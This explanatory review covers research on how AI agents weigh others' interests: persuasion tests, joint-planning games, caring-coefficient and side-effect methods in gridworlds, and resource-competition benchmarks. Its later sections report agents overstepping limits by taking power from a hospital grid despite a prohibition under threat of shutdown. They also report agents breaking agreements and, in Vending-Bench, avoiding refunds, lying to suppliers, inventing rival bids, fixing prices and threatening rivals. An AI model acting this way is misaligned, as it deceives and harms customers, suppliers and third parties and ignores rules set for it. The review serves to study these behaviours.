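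The target is a simple program that chooses the best proposal according to its preferences and the information it has. It answers questions about both truthfully but provides nothing unless asked. The persuader receives a list of the target's information and preferences in the Revealed condition, but has to ask about them in the Hidden condition.

A persuader who reveals facts at random occasionally wins. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are ruinous and five make no difference, so the chance of winning after n random disclosures, with repeats allowed, is

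P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the second is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The product peaks at about 7.5% when n is 6. Moore and colleagues used a higher baseline of 10% in their statistical tests.

They tested 124 people and several models, including OpenAI's o1-preview. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), repeated the test with the later model o3.

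| Persuader | Success when Revealed | Success when Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | roughly 10–20% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

o1-preview has a range because different comparisons in the first paper gave slightly different results. Neither model did significantly better than the baseline in the Hidden condition, but both were far better than humans at choosing what to reveal once they had the target's beliefs and preferences.

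The models' main problem was asking too few questions. Humans asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40% of games, while no model in the first study did so in more than 23%. o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for humans. In the Hidden condition, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while humans asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5.

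Small changes to the task made a large difference. In tests of 20 games each, o1-preview succeeded 60% of the time after seeing an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not noticeably help. The model could always ask, but it did so reliably only when the format listed asking as an option. This is good evidence that its low scores came partly from how it searched for a plan, not only from an inability to use what it learned about the target. It also asked more often when the instructions described the target as an automated system instead of another player, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it asks only when it regards the other side as a person.

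Against real people, o3 did much better. In one experiment, human targets played a role with assigned preferences, and in another they used their own. When the targets' mental states were hidden, o3 succeeded in 51% of games in the first experiment and 43% in the second, compared with 34% and 37% for human persuaders, but neither difference was significant. When the mental states were revealed, o3 succeeded in 66% and 94% of games, compared with 35% and 54% for human persuaders, and both differences were significant. The 94% comes from only 18 games.

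In the role-playing experiment, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions per game when people's knowledge and preferences were hidden, and the program would have accepted its argument in only 2% of those games. Moore and colleagues think that people volunteered information and responded to rhetoric, so o3 could persuade them without working out what they believed. An agent that sells or campaigns successfully may therefore have a poor model of its audience.

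A good model of the audience would not necessarily be reassuring either. To win at MindGames, a persuader has to withhold facts that would lead the target to prefer a different proposal. A persuader that gave the target's interests enough weight would reveal everything and lose. About an eighth of the time in the Hidden condition of the first study, o1-preview lost because it revealed too much, which led the target, a program, to the proposal that best fit the target's preferences. o1-preview was trying to win, so it didn't do this out of kindness, but the result means that a higher score can be worse for the target.

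### Agreeing on a plan and keeping to it

Most partners have some goals in common and some that conflict. *When Plans Collide*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies pairs of language-model agents in this position. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention and divides joint planning into three stages:

1. Mutual responsiveness: each agent finds out what it needs to know about the other.
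2. Joint plan formation: they negotiate one shared plan and commit to it, instead of making two separate plans.
3. Subplan execution: each does its part when the time comes.

Pairs of agents failed at every stage, sharing too little information, settling on early proposals made without it, and abandoning plans they had agreed to. *When Plans Collide* tests for these failures with a game in which two agents divide resources between private projects and researchers can calculate the best joint plan. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes a game of this kind in detail.

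In their version, a project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages, then both submit their purchases at the same time. If they ask for more of a resource in total than is available, neither earns anything. Each game has four rounds. Before using a scenario, the researchers checked that every model could find the best joint plan by itself when given all the information.

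The scenarios differ in how far the agents' goals conflict. The researchers measured this by dividing the highest possible joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the resources to itself. A ratio of 1 means both agents can get their best result. At 0.5, the pair can earn only as much in total as one of them could alone, so at least one agent has to accept less than its best result.

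The table gives the share of the best possible joint reward that pairs earned and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which they found a best joint plan.

| Pair | Strong conflict (0.5) | No conflict (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2% (38.4%) | 94.0% (86.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7% (27.5%) | 91.1% (79.4%) |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 56.8% (32.5%) | 76.1% (43.8%) |
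| Sonnet with GPT-5 mini | 79.8% (34.4%) | 97.9% (91.3%) |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen | 74.0% (31.9%) | 87.4% (69.4%) |
| Qwen with Sonnet | 63.8% (21.9%) | 85.1% (52.5%) |

Unlike the *Overcooked* agents, which did best with copies of themselves, these models did at least as well in mixed pairs when conflict was strong. Each mixed pair earned at least as much as either of its models did when paired with its own copy, mainly because mixed pairs were less likely to ask for more than was available. This may be because two agents that reason alike are more likely to want the same wood.

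Messages raised pairs' earnings under strong conflict from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best joint reward. But pairs often stopped looking for a better plan too early. When a round went tolerably but not optimally, and nobody had exceeded the supply, they repeated the same purchases 29.2% of the time. Taking turns would have been a natural way to be fair when the best joint plan favoured one side, but the higher earner alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2% of games.

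To test how much of the problem was missing information, Yao and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen each other's projects before they talked. The models' share of the best joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, but they were no more likely to find a best plan and stuck with poor plans about twice as often. An automated judge found that agents had mistaken ideas about each other in 1.0% of rounds, down from 37.5%, but still abandoned agreements in 13.8%, compared with 14.8% before. The judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, so its figures are approximate. Even so, it seems clear that better information about a partner is not enough to make an agent keep its agreements.

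Negotiation can also leave a strong planner worse off. SPIN-Bench includes Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances while competing for places called supply centres. In a four-player version, o1 finished with 17 centres when players could not negotiate and 10 when they could. GPT-4o finished with 15 without negotiation and 17 with it. The researchers suggest that social interaction disrupted o1's planning. But o1's messages favoured peace over conflict by about nine to one, so it may have won fewer centres partly because it was more cooperative. Ramesh and colleagues criticise SPIN-Bench for not reporting the number of Hanabi games. Without the number of Diplomacy games, it is hard to know how reliable these differences are.

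### Weak reasoning or indifference?

Most of the evidence from these failures is at least as consistent with weak reasoning as with language models not caring about their partners. The best test is the resource game's scenarios without conflict, where even a completely selfish agent would want the best joint plan because it gives both sides everything they could get alone. Pairs of Qwen agents still missed that plan in more than half of rounds. Selfishness can't explain this, so their planning must have failed. Under strong conflict, a missed joint plan is ambiguous, because the agent that has to give way may have reasoned correctly and refused.

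*Mind or Message?* (2026) found a similar problem in negotiations over several issues. Its 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither side could have done better without the other doing worse. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome, yet 76.6% of deals did not include it. Even an agent that gave no weight to its partner's interests would have wanted that outcome.

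Broken agreements are harder to interpret because different reasoning can lead to the same purchases. Yao and colleagues found in the agents' private reasoning that an agent that had proposed a split sometimes worked out its purchases again from scratch, without mentioning its proposal. Other times, an agent had an agreement but switched to a plan that earned it more. The first looks like forgetting and the second like putting its own reward ahead of a promise, but the partner who loses a round's reward can't tell which happened.

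Training results also suggest that the problem is a lack of skill. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on Hanabi games and ratings of possible moves, which brought it within 3 points of o4-mini. Its score on a different cooperative guessing game also rose by 11 percentage points. If indifference had been the main obstacle, practice at choosing moves would probably not have helped so much. But this is weak evidence about values, since the players in both games share a goal.

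Success in negotiation is just as ambiguous. *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading language-model agents negotiate as well as MBA students, which could mean they are good at finding deals that suit both sides or at getting the better of the other side. Knowing more about the other side does not always help an agent do either. In the simulated car sales of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents with extra information formed fairly accurate beliefs about the other side. Yet when the seller had this advantage, the buyer gained and the seller lost or failed to benefit. The agents' plans suggest that the seller was not being generous, though the prices alone might give that impression. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a higher trade-in price, and the seller offered accessories to bring that price back down.

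Measuring how much weight an agent gives a partner would require a situation in which the agent knows what the partner wants, can provide it, and has to give something up to do so. The Revealed condition of MindGames comes close, because the persuader knows what the target likes and which facts the target is missing. But the instructions tell the persuader that it must win the target over, so a model that withholds those facts may only be doing what the researchers asked.

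## Adding other agents' welfare to the reward in gridworlds

In a gridworld, a small simulated world made of square cells, researchers can set up a choice between an agent's own goals and other agents' welfare. They decide what each agent needs, add the other agents' welfare to the learning agent's reward, and measure how much the learning agent gives up for them.

### The side-effect problem

This work grew out of concern about side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes to its surroundings while pursuing a goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues warned that an objective that names only one goal may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Their example is a robot that breaks a vase because the vase stands on the best path between two points. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent for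 coffee kills everyone in the coffee shop who stands in its way.

Language-model agents with access to a computer's files have the same problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it a "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless request but also causes damage, for instance by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The user may never look for the damage because the task succeeded.

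In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) proposed judging changes by how they affect the other agents in the environment, because penalising each kind of damage separately would require a designer to think of them all in advance, and penalising every change would be too broad. As Amodei and colleagues noted, there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

### Caring coefficients

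Their method relies on value functions. A value function V gives the total reward that an agent can expect from a state s onwards if it follows a given policy, or rule for choosing actions:

V(s) = E[r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + … | s_t = s]

The discount factor γ, at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1), a cook gets a reward of −1 for each step, and a meal takes 12 steps. A tidy kitchen then has a value of −12 for the cook. If the previous user left a mess that takes three steps to clean, the value is −15.

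In the basic version, one agent learns and completes its task, and the others act afterwards. The learning agent's reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′ is:

- α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′) while the task continues
- α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′) on the step that ends it

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward. The sum is the expected value to the others of the state the agent leaves behind. It runs over possible value functions, each with a probability P(V). These functions can represent several people or several guesses about one person. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". When α₁ and γ are both 1, α₂ acts like the weight λ in the corridor example.

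The paper also has several variants:

- **Worst case.** The agent counts only the lowest V(s′) on the list. This guards against rare disasters, but one very pessimistic guess can determine the agent's behaviour.
- **No credit for help.** The agent counts the lower of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. It loses reward for making others worse off and gains nothing for making them better off, much like the cut-off in the courtesy term for self-driving cars. It can still harm somebody and then do just enough good to make up for it.
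- **Separate coefficients.** Each person i has their own coefficient, αᵢ.
- **The worst-off agent.** The agent counts only the person for whom αᵢ times the expected value is lowest.
- **Acting at the same time.** The agent receives αᵢ times each other agent's expected reward at every step, instead of a value at the end.

In the worst-off version, a larger coefficient can, oddly, make the agent either more or less likely to act for a person, depending on the sign of the values. When values are negative, as they are when every step has a penalty, a larger coefficient lowers the person's score and makes them more likely to be treated as the worst-off. When values are positive, it raises their score, so the agent is less likely to act for them.

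The variants lead to different behaviour when six agents take turns to enter a room through different doors, play with a doll and leave it for the next. With α₂ at 10, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others if it maximises their average value. In the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the most distant agent is as close to it as possible. If it gets no credit for helping, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

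Another version considers which tasks others can still carry out, instead of their expected rewards. In one test, the agent had to leave the key to a mail room in one of three places. The nearest was open to two of the five other agents, the next to four, and the farthest to all five. The agent chose the nearest place when the coefficient α₂ was 1, the next when it was 5, and the farthest when it was 25. Including the fifth agent was worth one extra step to the agent at a coefficient of 5, and five extra steps at 25.

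### An incentive never to finish

The basic formula can make an agent put off finishing its task. If the other agents lose reward at every step, their values are negative even when the agent has left the environment in the best possible state for them. The agent receives this negative value only when it finishes.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step, γ is 0.99, and the others' expected value is −150 whatever the agent does. With both coefficients at 1, finishing on the next step gives a total of about −150. Discounting shrinks the later penalties, so continuing forever gives only −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100, and the agent does best by never finishing.

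Alamdari and colleagues proved that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish from any state. Carrying on for ever would then give a total reward of minus infinity, while a policy that is certain to finish has a finite total. The proof also needs α₁ to be above zero, although the proposition does not list this as a condition. A completely selfless agent has no step penalty of its own and could still wait for ever. The step penalty therefore gets a considerate agent to finish, but it also makes pushing past people in a corridor attractive.

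### One key for two agents

Alamdari and colleagues tested the coefficients in Craft-World, a gridworld inspired by *Minecraft*. It has a toolshed, a materials shop and a factory. Agents have to fetch wood and a hammer, make a box in the factory and leave. The factory is locked, there is only one key, and agents can put it down in only two places.

In the first experiment, the second agent entered after the first had left. Each action reduced the reward by 1, and leaving spare wood in the factory for the next agent reduced it by another 12. The researchers trained the first agent 700 times, raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in small steps. When α₂ was 0, the first agent left with the key, so the second agent could not make a box. When α₂ was slightly above 0, the first agent returned the key on its way out. At high values, it also took spare materials to the factory and left the key near the door where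 the next agent would come in.

The agents' combined reward was highest at intermediate coefficients. This follows from the formula, because when both coefficients are 1, the agent maximises the sum of the two rewards. Above 1, it will take more than one extra step to save the other agent one step.

In the second experiment, both agents were in Craft-World at the same time, and the second agent followed fixed rules. The table gives the rewards and, in the last column, the total that the first agent maximises.

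| What the first agent does | Its own reward | Second agent's reward | Total with coefficient α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −24 − 123α₂ |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −25 − 33α₂ |
| Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −33 − 25α₂ |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once α₂ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so the first agent waits only if α₂ is above 1. Returning the key improves the combined reward from −147 to −58, while waiting only moves an eight-step penalty from the second agent to the first. In this world, an α₂ just above 0.011 is therefore enough to get the whole gain in combined reward.

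The very low threshold depends on the penalty the designers chose for failure. The second agent loses 100 points if it can't do its task, and the remaining 23 of its 123 presumably come from its steps. If the penalty were F points instead, returning the key would benefit the second agent by F − 10, and the threshold would be 1/(F − 10). With F at 20, the first agent would need a coefficient of 0.1. With F at 10, being locked out would score no worse than waiting for the key, because an agent that gives up early saves steps.

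No matter how heavily the reward weights the second agent's welfare, that agent still has no part in the decision, because it can't ask for the key or say that it doesn't need it.

Separate coefficients can also lead the learning agent to help one agent in a way that burdens another. In another gridworld, three agents have to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The learning agent gives its own reward and the third agent's a weight of 1. It crosses the garden if the owner's weight is 0 and walks around it if the weight is 1. At 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer way. Since the fence prevents a loss of 20 points to the owner, building it becomes worthwhile at a weight a little above 2.5. The learning agent takes the third agent's detour into account,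 but the third agent has no say in whether the fence is built.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggested other ways to combine people's interests. One gives more weight to those who expect to do worse, and another has members of a group vote. The paper applies the idea to AI systems that work with little supervision but contains no new experiments.

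### Imagining oneself in the other's place

An agent that doesn't have the others' value functions could use its own as a substitute. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built on this idea, loosely inspired by the golden rule. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The empathic version trains two of them. The first learns the agent's own rewards as usual. After each move, the software constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and the other have swapped places, and uses the first network to estimate how well the agent would do there. The second network, which chooses the actions, learns from

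β × (the agent's own value) + (1 − β) × (its value in the other's place)

where β is the agent's selfishness. Dividing by β shows that this is equivalent to a weight on the other of λ = (1 − β)/β, which is 1 when β is 0.5 and 3 when β is 0.25.

In one test, a robot earned 1 point for each step it kept working, in a room where a cat wandered at random. Each could harm the other in a collision, and a harmed cat left the room. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which also helped them survive because the cat was the only danger. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. They had learned that collisions could end their own run, and through the swap they applied that lesson to the cat without being told that harming cats was bad.

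In the other test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries, each worth 0.1 less to its collector than the one before. They split the batteries most equally when β was 0.5. When β was 0.25, the robot collected fewer than the human.

The method fails when the other agent's needs differ from the agent's own. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not help a cat. Their software also needed hand-written code to swap the two agents' positions, even when the cat was out of the robot's sight, and could handle only one other agent. As one remedy, they suggest letting the other agent signal when it has been harmed.

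*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) later tested the empathic Q-network in a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats, but this reward doesn't account for broken vats or trapped people. The empathic Q-network rescued people whose vats were close to the agent's shortest path, but did badly when a rescue required a detour.

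The training formula probably explains this. The second network accounts for the other's position only one step ahead and uses the agent's selfish values after that. The trapped person's situation improves only when the vat breaks, so the earlier steps of a detour get no credit.

Tong and colleagues combined an empathy term with a penalty for side effects. Both use value estimates that the agent learned from its own experience, which included getting trapped in vats. The table shows the effect of each term in three of their six layouts.

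| Layout and measure | Goal and step cost only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat in the way: people rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off to the side: people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The agent whose reward ignored other agents' welfare rescued 98.7% of people in the second layout because its shortcut went through the vat. When the vat was off to the side, it rescued nobody. The side-effect penalty made the agent protect the vat and leave the person inside, so avoiding damage is not the same as considering people's welfare.

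In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) extended the idea to larger games. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it observes other agents doing, without seeing their rewards. In Clean Up, five agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat, but the apples stop growing unless an agent cleans a river, which earns nothing. Ordinary learners rarely clean it.

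Agents that received the others' true rewards, and gained when the others did well, collected a total of 1,530 apples. But the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents using a self-referenced version, with a penalty for inequality and a forecast of each agent's future rewards, collected about 12% fewer apples. Each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. A group can evidently earn a high total reward while sharing the work and rewards very unfairly, which matters for any agent that maximises a weighted sum. When the agents could see only part of the map, those using this self-referenced version stopped cooperating because their forecasts became unreliable. Another self-referenced version continued to work.

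Mohamed and colleagues also made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents. The self-referenced agents still divided the returns more evenly than those with access to true rewards, but the two that valued apples more did not get noticeably more of them. The difference in preferences was mild, since all five agents still valued apples. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't handle agents whose rewards come from different events, such as the robot at the socket and the cat.

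### Penalties based on the agent's own future tasks

A different approach considers no other agents at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra reward of

w × Σ F(i) × γ^N(i)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, N(i) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and w is the weight on future tasks. A task that has become impossible adds nothing. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every task involving an intact vase.

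Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible gives it a reason to interfere with other people. If a human is about to eat some sushi, every future task involving that sushi will soon be impossible, so the agent takes it away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues added a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In a deterministic environment, the agent gets credit for a future task only up to what it would have received by following the baseline. The human would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no credit for saving it.

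In their gridworld tests with an exact calculation, the agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. Both versions avoided side effects in the other tests where the exact calculation was feasible. A neural network that approximated the calculation was less reliable, causing about one side effect per episode in the hardest test, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

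The approach protects other people only as far as their future tasks resemble the agent's. In the published version of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) compared this approach, without the baseline policy, with their own method in a shared kitchen. Each cell below gives the extra steps for the learning agent, then for the next agent.

| Situation | Own task only | Own future tasks | Other agent's value |
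|---|---|---|---|
| An open fridge spoils the food | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The next cook has a peanut allergy | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| The next cook is too short to reach the top shelf easily | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

Closing the fridge is useful to any future cook, so both methods do it. But the learning agent has no allergy, so if it considers only its own future tasks, it cleans the kitchen without disinfecting it. It is also tall, so it may put the salt on the top shelf.

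A do-nothing baseline would also remove the reward for preheating the oven and for freeing somebody who would otherwise stay trapped. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because bad outcomes that happen by default are not the agent's doing. That is reasonable for a method meant to avoid causing damage, but it means the method can't replace giving weight to people's welfare.

Besides causing physical damage, an agent's actions can change what others know or believe, a side effect that Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) consider in *Epistemic Side Effects*. For example, an agent might put the factory key back in the second of its two places while its colleague still believes it is in the first. The key is available, but the colleague may waste time looking for it.

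### Where the values and coefficients come from

In the Craft-World and kitchen experiments, the researchers gave the learning agent the other agents' value functions or rewards. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a real system could obtain these by observing its environment, running simulations or asking many people, but they tested none of these methods. If the values are wrong, the agent may put great effort into something nobody wants, or do harm that it calculates as a benefit. Empowerment methods, which later studies apply to language models, are designed to preserve people's control over their situation without first working out their goals.

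The coefficients are hard to set partly because rewards have no natural unit. Raising the garden owner's loss from 20 to 40 has the same effect on the agent as doubling the owner's coefficient, so whoever sets these numbers decides whose interests prevail.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the guesswork. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) estimates each agent's weight on others from its behaviour, but assumes that the agents know each other's rewards. An agent that copied people's weights would also copy their favouritism. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, a relative of the future-task method, and adjusts the penalty's weight during use to keep the violation rate within a guaranteed limit. Someone still has to choose the limit and decide what counts as a violation. *An Approach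 to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) limits harm to the recipient and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit, but the designers still have to define harm.

The size of the environment is another problem. When Alamdari and colleagues had two agents act in Craft-World at once, the number of possible states grew so much that they had to remove the option of carrying spare materials. Mohamed and colleagues' games are much larger but still have only a few actions and simple rewards.

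Language models don't need a list of every possible state, and researchers have begun to train them on related objectives. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) comes closest to caring coefficients. It calculates the best choices in an economic game under explicit utility functions, including a moral one, and trains GPT-4o to make the same choices. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's decisions match a chosen ethical theory. The model's score for utilitarian decisions on unfamiliar cases rose from about 0.21 to 0.96. Both studies suggest that training can change which preferences a model's answers express. However, choosing well in a described dilemma is easier than noticing, partway through a task, that someone else needs the key.

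*RLVP* (2026) trains agents on longer tasks in system administration and customer service. It rewards the outcome and separately penalises breaking rules, such as checking a condition before acting and not repeating a request that somebody has just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke the rules. Adding the penalty almost eliminated violations and kept success high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without it, so this result is weak evidence on whether an agent can be both careful and useful. The penalties also cover only the rules that the designers wrote down, so the original side-effect problem remains for any harm they did not foresee.

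## Language-model agents competing for resources and profit

Unlike the gridworld experiments, many tests of language-model agents leave other agents' welfare out of the reward. Researchers score the agent on points, survival or money and record what it does to others.

### Points and harm in text adventures

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, an early large test of this kind with 134 interactive stories and more than half a million scenes. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and picks one of several options, and it earns points for achievements in the story. The researchers had GPT-4 label the scenes for deception, physical harm, gaining power over others and similar behaviour. They then compared the total harm along each agent's path with that of an agent that chose at random.

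An agent trained through reinforcement learning to collect points did more harm than the random one. Its reward did not favour harm itself, but the agent often reached points through harmful choices, much as the shortest path in one gridworld ran through a water vat. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had not practised the stories, did less harm. When a prompt told them to behave morally, they did even less harm but scored fewer points. Pan and colleagues concluded that points and ethics are in some tension, but that it is possible to build agents that do better on both.

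It is hard to know how much choices made in fiction reveal, because a person who picks the assassin's option in an interactive novel hasn't shown any desire to kill. Later tests replaced stories with simulations in which the agent acts as an AI.

### Sharing a battery or taking power from hospitals

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of the same language model into a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. Each copy starts with a supply of power, loses one unit per turn and shuts down for good if it runs out. The prompt gives survival for 13 rounds as the agent's primary goal. An agent can get more power in three ways:

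- draw between 0.5 and 5 units a turn from a shared battery
- receive units from another agent, if both are at a discussion table
- take 10 units from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes

The prompt forbids using the grid and calls it "a major ethical violation". Under scarcity, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10. By the researchers' count, an agent needs 12.5 units to survive, so all four survive if each draws 2.5 from the battery. In two easier versions, the agents start with 15 or 30 units, which is enough to survive without drawing more.

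The researchers ran each of eleven models ten times in each version. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never used the grid, while Qwen 2.5 72B used it 31.3 times per run under scarcity. Only about half of the agents that behaved ethically by obeying the rule survived, because they managed the battery badly and did not coordinate.

Scarcity made some models behave worse, but the need to survive explains little of what they took. An agent with 10 units needs to use the grid only once to last the whole run, so four uses in total would have kept all four Qwen agents alive. When they started with 30 units each, more than twice what they needed, they still used the grid an average of 19.7 times.

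Mohammadi and Yavari also found that agents almost never transferred power to each other, which they interpret as a lack of cooperation. This evidence is weaker, because the best plan under scarcity is to split the battery equally, which requires no transfers. Agents also have to spend turns getting to the table, and the prompt includes the warning that "every turn you spend talking costs you precious power".

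The researchers then gave two of the worst-behaving agents a simulated conscience. A variable called cortisol rises by 10 when an agent uses the grid and falls by 1 each turn. While cortisol is above a threshold, the software adds to the agent's prompt that it feels "a strong sense of guilt" and an impulse to put things right. A second variable, endorphin, produces a message about satisfaction after transfers and time at the table. Another version also stores a memory of each violation and the guilt that followed. For comparison, the researchers tried an ordinary prompt that described these feelings in advance.

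The table shows the share of turns in which agents used the grid.

| Version | Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 69% | 47% | 60% | 37% |
| Feelings described in advance | 16% | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| Feelings reported after the act | 16% | 9% | 13% | 7% |
| Feelings reported, with memory | 11% | 7% | 8% | 2% |

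Without the memory, the mechanism clearly beat the ordinary prompt only for Qwen under scarcity. For Gemini, a few sentences about guilt produced most of the effect, whether they came before or after the act. Mohammadi and Yavari noticed that agents with the ordinary prompt sometimes planned to break the rule first and make up for it later, which is harder if they don't expect the guilt.

But guilt that comes only after the act can't prevent the first violation. With the memory version, Qwen agents under scarcity used the grid 3.9 times per run, or about once per agent. That is a large improvement, but the hospitals still lose 39 units of power.

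### Moving at the neighbours' expense

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, tested a milder conflict, in which no action was forbidden. Their 225 agents live in nine city blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's utility depends on ρ, the share of its block's places that are occupied:

- 2ρ if ρ is at most 0.5
- 1.5 − ρ if ρ is above 0.5

Everyone gets the maximum utility of 1 if each block has 25 residents. Overcrowding lowers utility less than an equal shortage of residents does, so agents have an incentive to leave emptier blocks. Suppose one block has 20 residents and another has 25. An agent that moves from the first to the second raises its own utility from 0.80 to 0.98. The 19 neighbours it leaves behind lose 0.04 each and its 25 new neighbours lose 0.02 each, for a total loss of 1.26. If the agent weights other residents' utility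 by λ, the move is worthwhile only if 0.18 is more than 1.26λ, so an agent with λ above one seventh stays.

Li and colleagues told the agents to consider both their own utility and everyone's total utility, but didn't tell them how to balance the two. Qwen2.5-7B, o1-mini and o3-mini mostly favoured their own utility. These three became more altruistic when they could post on an anonymous message board and like each other's messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models consistently favoured the total utility, even when that lowered their own.

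Because the instructions named the total as something to consider, the study measures how models weigh an interest they have been told about, not whether they would notice it unprompted. Some of the apparent egoism may also come from poor calculation, since seeing that the other block is nicer is easier than working out how moving there would affect 44 other residents.

### A year of running a vending machine

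Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests how language models run a business over a long period. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the agent's balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

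The instructions tell the agent to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the prompt for this version, which states that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and the rest face shutdown.

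Several models released in 2026 saved money by ignoring customers. Claude Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of the year, according to Claude World, a fan site. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds and paid customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

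Lying to suppliers was also profitable. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered only from them, although it was also buying elsewhere, and got a 40% discount. Opus 5 invented rival bids, and Claude Fable 5 claimed to have a lower quote from a competing distributor.

The models treated rival businesses in more varied ways. Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel. An early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. Claude Opus 4.8 did not deceive anyone in the runs that Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes, but it still fixed prices. After one agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and often threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

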